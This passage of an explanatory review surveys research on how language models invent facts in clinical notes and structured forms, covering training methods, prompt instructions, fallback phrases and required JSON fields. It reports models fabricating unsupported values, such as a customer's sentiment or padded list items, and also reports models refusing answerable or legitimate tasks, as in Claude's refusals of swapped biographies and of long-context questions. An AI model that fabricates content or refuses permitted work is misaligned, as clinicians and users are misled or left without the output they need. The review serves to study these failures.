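| After preference training as well | 91.0% | 28.0% | 93.3% | 52.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 16.3% | 86.2% | 65.2% |
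| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 27.9% | 90.2% | 67.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, state-of-the-art models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs. That figure comes from the full version, where outputs that only omit something also count as failures. The partial version gives a better estimate of fabrication. In that version, about 32% of GPT-4o's outputs contained at least one unsupported claim, and about 10% of its claims were unsupported. These rates are still high for a task in which the model has all the information it needs.

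Perfect scores were much less common with longer inputs. GPT-4o had a perfect $F_1$ on 47.3% of simplified explanations, which came with an average of 12.5 statements, but on only 7.7% of the longest biographies, which came with an average of 50.5.

He and colleagues trained their own model in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on examples in the new format, keeping only those whose text matched the statements closely. For the second, they deleted some of the statements at random and had the model write a new answer from the rest. This gave them two answers to the same request, and the better one depended on the input:

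- With all the statements, the original answer is better, because the new one leaves things out.
- With the reduced list, the new answer is better, because the original contains facts that are no longer supported.

The second comparison is very close to what the discharge summaries lacked. It trains the model to prefer an answer that its input supports over a fuller one that may also be true. The researchers used only one of the two comparisons for each example, choosing the first when deleting statements seemed to have badly damaged the answer. They judged the damage by how low a probability another model assigned to the answer.

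Training raised precision in the partial version from 73.6% to 93.3%, slightly above GPT-4o. But the second stage had a mixed effect, as the share of outputs with no unsupported claims fell from 57.8% to 52.9%. (The paper's figures for the two separate tasks average 49.3%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint, but the share fell either way.) The fall may be because the model had trouble keeping its news summaries to 20 to 25 words, and longer summaries contain more claims and so more chances for an error.

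In the hardest task, models had to write biographies with the names swapped, such as one of Oscar Wilde as the discoverer of quantum mechanics. Llama's $F_1$ was 83.5% on the ordinary versions and 23.7% on the swapped ones. After both stages of training, its score on the swapped ones rose to 81.0%, although He and colleagues had not deliberately trained it on false statements. Claude 3.5 scored 1.0%, mainly because it refused to write the swapped biographies. The task counts refusals as failures, though many users would prefer them.

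The supplied statements had no duplicates or contradictions and covered what the answer needed, whereas hospital charts are much messier. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did the scoring, so some of the measured errors may be scoring mistakes.

### When the supplied text and memory agree

A training example can be fully supported by its input and still teach a model to ignore that input. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, which looked at instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning on a broad mix of requests and responses. They gave models passages that contradicted well-known facts. In one passage, the Afghan government moves its capital from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, and the model is asked to name the capital. Answering "Herat" counts as relying on the passage.

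Reliance on the text rose and then fell during training. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, it rose from 40% to almost 90% on invented world events and then gradually declined. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data. Scores on standard tests, including one of reading comprehension, kept improving long after the decline began, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the decline. The same pattern appeared in three model families and with three training sets.

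Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the decline on questions about capitals. It still occurred when they removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals, and when they trained only on examples that came with a text. It almost disappeared when they removed the 25% of those examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the text.

They explain this with a simplified one-layer network. Suppose that the network gives a share $a$ of its attention to the supplied text and $1-a$ to the subject of the question, such as "Thailand". If $v_{\text{text}}$ and $v_{\text{subject}}$ are the scores that each contributes to the possible answers, the total is

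$$z = a\,v_{\text{text}} + (1-a)\,v_{\text{subject}}$$

A training step then changes $a$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \big\langle v_{\text{text}} - v_{\text{subject}},\; e - p \big\rangle$$

Here $p$ holds the model's current probabilities, and $e$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. The difference $e-p$ is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability and close to zero when that probability is near 1.

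If only the text contains the answer, the text supports it more strongly than the model's memory does, and the training step increases attention to the text. If the question is about Thailand's capital and the text names Bangkok, the model's memory may support Bangkok more strongly than the text does, and the step reduces attention to the text. Early in training, the examples that require the text have the larger errors, so attention to the text grows. Once the model can answer them, their errors shrink, and training on the examples it can answer from memory reduces that attention again. The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions. In the real Llama model, attention to the text did rise and then fall, but Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

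Hospital notes probably contain many examples of this second kind, because much of what doctors write is routine. A model can often guess that a patient with pneumonia received antibiotics without reading the chart. Training on such notes could teach the model to rely less on the chart, even if every statement is supported, and the errors would then appear when the chart departs from the routine. This is an inference, since none of these tests used clinical notes. They also used texts that contradict the model's memory, whereas a fabrication in a note typically adds something the chart leaves out.

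The filter that worked for Goyal and colleagues wouldn't remove unsupported facts from discharge summaries. It discards examples whose answers are easy to predict without the source text. An unsupported dose of 1,000 mg is hard to predict without the chart, so the filter would tend to keep it as an example that needs the chart, even though the dose is just as hard to predict with the chart. A filter would have to compare how hard each fact is to predict with and without the chart to distinguish facts missing from the chart from those the model should look up there.

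Goyal and colleagues also evaluated the Llama model throughout training with and without the instruction "Answer the question based on the input context only". The model's reliance on the text declined in much the same way in both cases, so the instruction didn't protect it from the effect of its training. However, the test measured whether the model followed a contradictory text, not whether it invented facts.

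Their remedies had limited success. Adding contradictory passages equal to 10% of the training set improved reliance on the text in similar tests, but not when the model was asked to end a famous quotation with the wrong word. The added passages also cut accuracy on ordinary reading comprehension from 76% to 62%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless also trains on contradictory passages for the same reason.

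*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also reports that instruction tuning can weaken a model's ability to use information from the user's text. The 2024 version reports that examples which depend on such text were rare in all three training sets examined. Marking those examples with a special indicator during training improved performance on tasks that need the text.

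### Adding a fact checker

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2025), Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an earlier database from the same hospital, and checked the model's output afterwards. They removed duplicates and incomplete records from the training data but describe no step for removing unsupported statements.

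The checker splits the summary and the patient's record into small propositions, each with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. It pairs each proposition in the summary with the most similar one in the record, then applies fixed rules to the pair. A creatinine level of 1.2 fails if the record gives 2.1, and "no evidence of pneumonia" fails if the record describes treatment for pneumonia. On 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of 89% and a recall of 82%.

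Its verdicts can reflect omissions as well as fabrications. Under one rule, a summary that mentions pneumonia must also mention antibiotics if the patient received them. A summary can fail for leaving out the antibiotics even though the pneumonia is in the record.

Two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries (93%) consistent with the records. That matches the number that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Sixty-five summaries (62.5%) scored 5, the only score that meant "fully supported".

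Zeba and colleagues evaluate the summariser and the checker separately. The clinicians rated only the fine-tuned model's summaries, so their ratings don't show whether fine-tuning made them more or less accurate.

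## What a plain instruction not to invent changes

In a short note, *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* (2024), Yoav Goldberg argued that writing "do not hallucinate" in a prompt doesn't ask the impossible. Goldberg, an early critic of supervised training on facts a model doesn't know, wrote that theisntruction had at first seemed absurd to him, because a model that could tell its inventions from its knowledge presumably wouldn't write them.

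Goldberg's note sets two conditions for following an instruction. First, the network must be able to do the task, which here means that something inside it must differ between recalling a fact and improvising one, in a way that can affect the output. As evidence for this difference, the note cites studies in which researchers read from a network's activations whether it was "lying" or whether a question was unanswerable. Second, the network must connect the words of the instruction to that difference. Goldberg thought preference training could easily supply the connection, by showing the model pairs of answers to prompts that include "don't hallucinate" and rewarding the answer that invents less. Goldberg also suggested that training could concentrate probability on the most likely answer. This would prevent some wrong answers caused by random sampling, but only if the right answer is in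 the weights.

Goldberg reported no experiment and only presumed that companies had trained their models this way. One reader replied that the instruction works in practice "up to a point", and more easily with larger models. Another objected that a system which only manipulates symbols can't determine which of many possible worlds is the real one. That objection is serious when a model answers from memory, but it matters much less for a clinic note, where the model only has to compare its text with the transcript, not determine whether the patient's lungs are clear.

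Goldberg also wondered why anyone should have to ask a model not to invent facts. This may be because training rewards guessing, as Vempala argues, so an instruction would have to override a learned default. Goldberg guessed that constant caution has drawbacks that companies want to avoid. One such drawback is losing right answers, as a model did in the relabelling experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

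All the evidence in this section comes from general models without domain fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned for medicine or science might respond differently to the same instruction.

### A warning about false details in clinical cases

*Large Language Models Demonstrate Widespread Hallucinations for Clinical Decision Support* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *Communications Medicine*, 2025) tested a one-line caution. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test. The models responded to the cases first without the caution, then with a line warning that the information might be inaccurate.

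There were 300 cases and six models. A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed doubt, flagged a possible error or simply left the detail out. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives these rates, where the unit is the response:

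| Model | Without the caution | With the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |

The caution cut the average error rate by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, described it as cutting errors "nearly in half". Even GPT-4o with the caution accepted a made-up detail in nearly one case in four. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

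The caution tells a model to distrust its input, while a prohibition on adding information tells it to keep to its input. If a patient says she has a disease that doesn't exist, a scribe following the prohibition should record that she said so. Omar and colleagues' scoring could count that note as a hallucination, although the transcript supports it. If the scribe also describes the usual treatment for the disease, it has added a statement the transcript doesn't support. The overall rates combine both kinds of response, so they don't show how often the models invented anything beyond the planted detail.

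Lowering the temperature made no real difference. The program divides every token's score by the temperature before the softmax, so a lower temperature makes the most probable token even more probable. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model chooses once between accepting a made-up disease and questioning it. Halving the temperature from 1 raises the probability of accepting from 0.7 to about 0.84, but lowers it to about 0.16 if it started at 0.3. These effects can cancel across a mixture of cases, which may have happened here. The result also fits Goldberg's proviso, because concentrating probability on the likeliest answer can't help if that answer is wrong.

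### What a cue changes inside the network

Goldberg's first condition requires the network to detect that something is missing. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) looked for this in seven models, using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions that lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170 to an altered problem that asked how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, but also required the two letters to be the same.

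The researchers compared four prompts:

- The "standard" prompt asks the model to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box.
- The "aware" prompt also allows the model to state that the problem is unsolvable, and tells it to put the word "unsolvable" in the box if so.
- The "biased" prompt adds "It is highly likely that the problem is unsolvable."
- The "conditioned" prompt also names the likely reason, either a contradiction or missing information. The researchers used it only on unsolvable problems.

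All seven models abstained more often on unsolvable problems as the cues grew stronger. They rarely abstained on solvable problems, even when the biased prompt wrongly indicated that the problem was probably unsolvable, so they were doing more than following the prompt.

Xiros and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on each model's activations to see what had changed inside the networks. The knowledge classifier predicted whether the problem was unsolvable, and the verbalisation classifier predicted whether the response would treat it as unsolvable. On the licence-plate problem, the knowledge classifier predicted "unsolvable", while the verbalisation classifier correctly predicted that Llama would answer anyway. The table shows, for three of the models, how often these predictions changed on unsolvable problems when a cue replaced the standard prompt.

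| Model | Cue | Only verbalisation changed | Only knowledge changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Aware | 18.9% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biased | 35.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Aware | 24.0% | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Biased | 29.5% | 8.6% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Aware | 34.6% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biased | 55.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that the cues mainly changed the models' responses to a problem and had less effect on their internal representations of it. On this account, an instruction can help when a model represents the gap but would otherwise answer anyway, though it can do little when the model doesn't represent the gap.

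Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers trained the classifiers. Whether a problem is solvable doesn't depend on the prompt, so training the knowledge classifier on all the prompts together makes its output less likely to change with the wording. The verbalisation classifier's output had to change with the wording because the responses did. The knowledge classifier was also weak for Llama, scoring 0.655 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

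A further test gave mixed support. Xiros and colleagues pushed the activations in the directions the classifiers had found, to see if the models would abstain more. Two Qwen models did, but Llama and Gemma didn't, so in those models the classifiers may have been reading information that doesn't affect whether the model answers. At high strength, the push also made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstain on roughly 60% to 80% of solvable problems, unless the researchers applied it only where the knowledge classifier detected an unsolvable one.

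Questions about a supplied text are closer to clinic notes than mathematics is. In an experiment on such questions by Slobodkin and colleagues (2023), a hint that a question might be unanswerable raised the $F_1$ score for abstention by up to 80 points. Xiros and colleagues cite this experiment, and Goldberg's note also includes it.

### Tasks where the information is always missing

The largest effect of an instruction not to invent comes from a study of genome writing, the insertion of new genes into a genome. *PEN-STACK* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that gives language models access to genome-writing design tools. It also tests models without these tools on 40 planning requests, each calling for six values that only specialised software can compute, such as the expected number of off-target sites, where an edit might be made by mistake. Each model answered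 with an ordinary prompt and with an explicit instruction not to fabricate.

| Model | Values invented, ordinary prompt | Values invented, with the instruction | Plans with an invented value, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0 of 40 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120B | 100% | 0% | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 97.1% | 2.1% | 5 of 40 |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Haiku gave at least seven different genes the same "writability" score of 0.78 and the same safety score of 0.82. This resembles the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described, in which a model gives the same answers whenever it doesn't know. Nemotron reasoned at length before answering and still invented every value.

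The comparison probably exaggerates what an instruction would do in normal use. The ordinary prompt told the models to fill in all six values, so the high starting rates partly reflect the models doing as they were told. The conflict between a prohibition and a required field comes up again under "Forms that require an answer when there is no evidence". All six values were also missing every time, so the test couldn't show whether the models would leave out values that were available.

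Two results of zero don't establish that the instruction always works. With no fabrications in $n$ independent trials, the 95% interval that Mahaboob Ali and colleagues use has an upper limit of

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

For 240 values the limit is 1.58%. But values in the same plan tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count the 40 plans, which gives a limit of about 8.8%. The unit also matters for Qwen, which invented 2.1% of values but did so in one plan in eight. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't guarantee anything across models, since nobody knows in advance which model will still invent values. They had an interest in that conclusion because they built the alternative, and they also wrote the requests, prompts and scoring rule. However, they published the transcripts and scored them mechanically.

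Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found no fabrication in 5,760 answers to questions about absent facts. Five models were given extracts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens from a generated fictional universe. When a question asked for a fact that the extract didn't state about a named entity, every model declined every time. The experiment varied the length and format of the extract but not the instruction, so it can't show whether telling a model not to invent facts makes a difference. It does show that recent general models can be very reliable at reporting that a supplied text lacks a fact.

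The task was easier than writing a clinic note. Each question asked for a single fact, so "that isn't stated" was a complete and natural reply. The names were new to the models, so they could not recall an answer, and nothing made one founding year much more plausible than another. A model writing a clinic note has to complete a whole document without being asked whether the doctor examined the chest, and "clear" is a very likely word after "Chest:". The mathematics problems were also harder, because a model may have to work through much of a problem before the gap appears. In Omar and colleagues' cases, nothing was visibly missing, and the model had to recognise that one detail among many true ones was false.

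Eliav's models also made the opposite mistake, refusing questions that the extract could answer. Some questions stated a wrong value for a fact in the extract, such as a star's width of 500 thousand kilometres where the text gave 412, and asked if it was right. The models agreed with the wrong value at most 8.3% of the time in any condition. But Claude Haiku, which refused none of these questions with the shortest extracts, refused 89.6% of them at 128,000 tokens, near its limit. Eliav acknowledges that the perfect score on absent facts may partly reflect a tendency to decline. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model still recalled more than 80% of stated facts at that length in three of the four formats.

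### Forbidding a word by name

People often worry that a prohibition draws attention to what it forbids. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this on a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model had to reply in one word, with or without an instruction not to use the obvious answer.

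The more probable the word was without the ban, the more often it appeared despite the ban. If $P_0$ is the word's probability without the ban, the average rate of violations roughly follows

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

By this formula, a word with a probability of 0.1 before the ban still appears about 6% of the time after it, and a word with a probability of 0.9 still appears about 39% of the time. Results for individual prompts varied widely around the average.

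The ban sometimes made the forbidden word more likely. This happened in 27% of the 624 failures, where the model's preferred answer still contained the word, and in 13% of the other 1,876 prompts. The total was about 410 prompts, or 16%. In 40% of the failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability but not by enough, and in the remaining third the probability changed little. Among failures, an increase was typical only for words that had been unlikely before the ban, and the model seldom failed on those.

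Rana traced the difference to the last six of the network's 28 layers. In failures, the feed-forward layers favoured the forbidden word more strongly and the attention layers suppressed it less. The model attended more to "Paris" than to "do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain why some bans fail. The comparison with successes is one of several corrections in the paper's second version.

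Rana's experiment shows that mentioning a word can make a model more likely to write that word. A general instruction such as "do not invent information" names no particular finding, so there is no obvious word for it to encourage. The experiment also gives little reason to think that the word "hallucinate" might encourage hallucination, as a reader of Goldberg's note suggested, because a model that invents a lung examination doesn't write "hallucinate". The risk is more plausible for a detailed prohibition such as "never write 'lungs clear' unless the doctor says so", which puts the unwanted phrase into the prompt. Rana proposes naming a category instead, such as cities rather than Paris, but didn't test this. For a clinic note, the equivalent would be "do not add examination findings".

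The effect of $P_0$ probably applies to a general prohibition more than priming does. The prohibition still has to overcome the probability that a statement had beforehand, so it is likely to be weakest against routine findings, which are also the inventions a reader is least likely to notice. The violation rates don't apply here, because Rana's model had to give a one-word answer while avoiding the right one, whereas a model writing a note can put "not mentioned". But a general prohibition allows "clear" if somebody listened to the chest, so the model must check the transcript before it can comply.

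### Saying what to write instead

A bare prohibition doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The instruction from Asgari and colleagues supplies a fallback phrase, "NOT MENTIONED", which affects a different score in the model's calculation. Suppose, as an invented example, that after "Chest:" the scores are 2 for "clear", 1 for "normal" and −1 for "not mentioned". A prohibition lowers the scores of "clear" and "normal", which are both unsupported, by 1.5 each, and a fallback instruction raises the score of "not mentioned" by 3.

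| Prompt | "Clear" or "normal" | "Not mentioned" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction | 96% | 4% |
| Prohibition only | 86% | 14% |
| Fallback only | 58% | 42% |
| Both | 23% | 77% |

The table shows how a prohibition can make invented words less likely and still fail, if the model has no likely alternative to them. I chose the sizes of the changes, so the table doesn't show that fallbacks are stronger than prohibitions.

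The mathematics experiment supports the idea of a fallback. None of its prompts prohibited invention, but abstention rose when the model was given permission to abstain and a word for doing so. Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, an older guide for developers, likewise recommends giving a model explicit permission to say "I don't know". None of these sources compares a bare prohibition with the same prohibition plus a fallback phrase, so how much the phrase adds is unknown. A hospital could find out by running all four combinations in the table on the same transcripts and checking for both invention and excessive abstention.

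A fallback phrase is useful even if it doesn't lower the fabrication rate. A model told only not to invent findings might drop the chest line, and a busy reader might not notice. If the note includes "Chest: not mentioned", the doctor can see the gap, and anyone can check the entry against the transcript.

The rest of the prompt may matter too. In a separate experiment, Eliav gave the same five models between 10 and 160 rules about matters such as length and required or forbidden words. With 10 rules, between 59% and 94% of responses obeyed all of them, depending on the model. With 40 rules the range was 9% to 31%, and with 80 it was 0% to 2%. A model given 80 rules could still usually obey any one of them, such as a prohibition on inventing. If it followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, it would obey all 80 in only 1.7% of responses. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to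 the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, so a prompt that works with one model needs testing again when a hospital switches to another.

How well an instruction works may also depend on what the model has to write. The hospital developers in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* told their model not to add new values, but still stopped using it for vital signs. They found it more reliable at extracting abnormal findings from radiology reports, which they attributed to the task being to highlight existing text rather than produce numbers.

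## Forms that require an answer when there is no evidence

Hospital software often stores a consultation as a form, with boxes for details such as smoking status and pain score. If nobody asked about smoking and the box accepts only "yes" or "no", a model can complete the form only by inventing an answer. If the prompt also prohibits invention, the model can't both follow that instruction and complete the form.

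The evidence in this section is mostly about output formats and instructions, and comes from general models without domain fine-tuning. One experiment, on legal citations, varied the training.

### How software enforces a form

Developers usually ask for the form in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with a value. A schema lists the permitted fields and values. It can make a field required, limit it to a fixed set of choices, or set a minimum length for a list. If the schema appears only in the prompt, the model can depart from it.

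To prevent this, many providers offer grammar-constrained decoding. A program turns the schema into rules for which tokens may come next, and removes all other tokens before the model picks one. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens and $p(w)$ is the model's own probability for a token, the new probability is

$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)}{\sum_{v \in A} p(v)} \quad \text{for } w \in A, \qquad p'(w) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

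Unlike a prohibition, this blocks an output completely. But it blocks whatever doesn't fit the form, not what the source record fails to support.

Suppose a model has to fill in a customer's mood on a form. It has a 90% chance of starting a refusal in prose, a 6% chance of writing "frustrated", a 2% chance of writing "neutral" and a 2% chance of writing "insufficient evidence". The grammar rules out the refusal. If the form lists only the two moods, "frustrated" rises to 75% and "neutral" to 25%. If the form also lists "insufficient evidence", that option gets only 20% and "frustrated" still gets 60%, because most of the model's probability of abstaining was on the prose refusal. Describing "insufficient evidence" in the prompt should raise its probability, though by how much depends on the model.

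Providers' rules also favour required fields. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says that every field must be required, although a field can accept "null", which marks an empty value. It warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, "which can result in hallucinations" if the input is unrelated to the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* allows at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields of mixed type, such as "number or null", and advises developers to make fields required where possible. A long medical form would soon reach these limits. A fixed-choice field can avoid them by including "not documented" as a choice, but a numeric field such as temperature has to be optional or of mixed type to allow for a missing value.

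### One ticket in three formats

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models the same inputs and questions and changed only the answer format. Forty of the inputs were social media posts with counts such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Another twenty were support tickets for untranscribed calls. Any definite claim about what the crowd thought or the customer said was therefore fabricated, so a program could score the forms by checking for definite values.

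The example below uses the paper's field names, with some made-up details. A ticket records a 14-minute phone call, high priority and three earlier contacts. Where the customer's words should be, it reads "call audio not transcribed". Asked in prose about the customer's mood and complaints, a model can answer: "There is no transcript, so the ticket doesn't show how the customer felt." The two forms might come back like this:

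| Field | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form without one |
|---|---|---|
| customer_sentiment (fixed choice) | insufficient_evidence | frustrated |
| main_complaints (list) | null | "Not available, no transcript" |
| representative_quote (free text) | null | "No quote available" |

Usman reports two rates, both calculated over whole outputs. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs that give a definite value for an unanswerable field when the form has no option for declining to answer. The Escape Utilization Rate is the share of outputs that avoid fabrication when the form has that option.

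### What thirteen models wrote

The table gives fabrication rates for the posts. Each commercial model had 40 trials per format, except Opus, which had 53 on each form. The last row averages nine open models with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters.

| Model | Prose | Form with the option | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
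| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models, average | 91% | 94% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It fabricated in one of 40 prose answers, in no forms with the option, and in every form without it. With tickets, it fabricated in every output without the option and in none of the others. A model that rarely fabricates in chat can therefore still do so every time it fills in database fields that require an answer.

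Ten of the thirteen models fabricated in 100% of their answers when the fields were required. This makes the form's effect look more general than it was, because the open models already fabricated in 91% of their prose answers, so the form could raise the rate only slightly for most of them. Usman calls the form a cause of hallucination, and the experiment supports that strongly for GPT-5.5 but only weakly for the other models.

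Eight of the nine open models also rarely used the option, taking it in 8% of trials or fewer. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 took it in 40%, although the paper's abstract says that all nine ignored it.

Usman then ran five of the open models with grammar-constrained decoding, for 40 trials each. The fixed-choice fields allowed "insufficient evidence", and the other fields accepted null. All five models still fabricated in every trial, and none abstained on the crowd's sentiment, its main themes or a representative reaction. Two did abstain on the level of controversy, in 12 trials altogether. Usman takes this to show that the models could abstain but wouldn't do so where it meant giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that thousands of likes make "positive" a probable value but don't suggest any particular level of controversy.

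Those models fabricated so often that enforcement could hardly make them worse. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested enforcement on models that often abstained. Three small Qwen models had to choose one of ten software tools or answer "None", in English and in Korean. Enforcing the grammar clearly reduced correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, even though the grammar always permitted "None". When one of the tools was right, accuracy rose in all six. Enforcement apparently made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one was suitable.

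### A prohibition against a required field

Usman also tested a system instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and told models to state plainly when there was no reaction data. When the models answered in prose, it cut the fabrication rate from 39% to 4%. When they had to fill in required fields with no option for reporting missing data, it had no effect on four of the six: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Gemma 4. The rate for Microsoft's phi-4 fell from 100% to 0% because it wrote null in every field. Opus rarely fabricated with or without the instruction.

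Each model had only ten trials with the instruction. If the instruction had lowered a model's true fabrication rate from 100% to 80%, the model would still have fabricated in all ten trials about 11% of the time. Usman measured the drop from 39% to 4% with an earlier version of the task, and the thirteen models averaged 75% in prose in the main experiment, so the prose and form results aren't directly comparable. The four failures show that a required field can lead a model to fabricate despite an instruction not to, but they don't show how often this will happen.

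The wording of the instruction may also matter. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) asked models to rate pain from transcripts that contained no information about it, and pressured them to answer. GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell to 18% with one wording of this kind of pressure, but not with two others.

If a form has no "insufficient evidence" option, a model can follow Usman's instruction only by breaking the form's rules. Phi-4 did this by answering null, which wasn't a permitted value. An enforced grammar would have prevented that. In the genome-writing experiment by Mahaboob Ali and colleagues, a prohibition stopped almost all invention even though the ordinary prompt asked for every value. Perhaps those models had an easier way to leave a value out. The paper on PhantomFill reports no trials that combine the prohibition with the "insufficient evidence" option, though a hospital would most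 want to use the two together. The combination might well work better than either measure alone, because the prohibition could make a model more likely to choose the option.

### Where a disclaimer fits

On tickets where the sentiment field had no option for expressing doubt, GPT-5.5 fabricated the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials. The tickets showed high priority and three earlier contacts, and the model chose "frustrated". It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the free-text field. A fixed-choice field doesn't allow such a remark, so the model can express doubt only if one of the choices means doubt. Numeric fields should have the same weakness.

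In the abstract, Usman also names lists with a minimum length as a form that leaves no room for a disclaimer. GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of 20 such lists, so it usually managed to hedge. A different problem arises when the source contains some true items, but fewer than the minimum. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open models to extract items such as requests from 558 real documents. When a schema in the prompt set a minimum above the true number, the share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. One email contained a single request, and a model that had to find three added a background sentence and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

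Those words are in the email, so about half of the added entries would pass a check that each one occurs in the source, but the email doesn't support listing them as requests. Similarly, a clinic form might list under current medication a drug that the doctor mentioned and rejected. When the decoder enforced the minimum, allowing "N/A" as an entry cut the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. When the decoder didn't enforce it, adding a line that said fewer items were acceptable removed the minimum's average effect, but the models then missed more true items.

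### Refusals that break the software

Haiku's fabrication rate with required fields was 0% because it refused all 40 times, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the form honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Software that expects JSON can't read these replies and may report an error. GPT-5.5 with the "insufficient evidence" option was the only combination in the experiment with no fabrication and no broken forms.

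On the tickets, Opus returned JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still doesn't match the schema, but a program can read it. A contributor to *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, recommends a schema that lets the model return either the completed form or a short object indicating that information is missing.

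Usman didn't test an enforced grammar on the commercial models, and Haiku might not refuse under one. Anthropic and OpenAI both let a refusal override the schema when a request is unsafe, but neither company's guide describes a similar exception for missing evidence. Many programs also send the error message back and ask again when a form is invalid, which may turn an honest short answer into a fabrication. When Barali and Paudel did this, padding became more common in every run they tested, rising from 10.0% to 69.0% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

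The three Claude models fabricated at very different rates, which did not follow model size. On posts without the option, Haiku fabricated in none of the trials, Sonnet in 90% and Opus in 13%. On the tickets, none of them fabricated in any format. When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't just general caution. Usman suggests that safety training may teach models to treat inventing a customer's words as worse than describing a crowd. The ticket form also required a verbatim quotation, which makes the invention more obvious. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary training and the models differ in many other ways. A good result on customer complaints is weak evidence of how the same model will fill in a form on another subject.

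### Medical and legal forms

PhantomFill has one author and uses short English inputs generated from templates. Forty posts built this way are less informative than forty unrelated documents. In the main test, every target field is unanswerable, whereas a clinical record usually supports some fields and not others. Usman expects medical records to behave the same way but didn't test any.

A test on real hospital notes found less fabrication. In *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fill in a 134-item form from 290 Italian emergency notes. They asked about each item separately and always allowed "unknown" as an answer. The model chose it for about 94% of the items that had no answer in the note, whereas Usman's Llama of the same size never used its option to avoid a fabrication. Asking about each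 item separately may have helped, and so may the length of the form, since most items on a long form have nothing in the note to suggest an answer.

About 96% of the items had no answer in the note, so even a low error rate produced many false entries. The model wrongly filled in about eight items per note. According to the clinicians' labels, between 62% and 79% of the values it entered were for items that should have been "unknown". The range is wide because the paper doesn't separate wrong values from missed ones. The model's 92% accuracy over all the items does not reflect how often this happened, and a program that always answered "unknown" would score about 96%.

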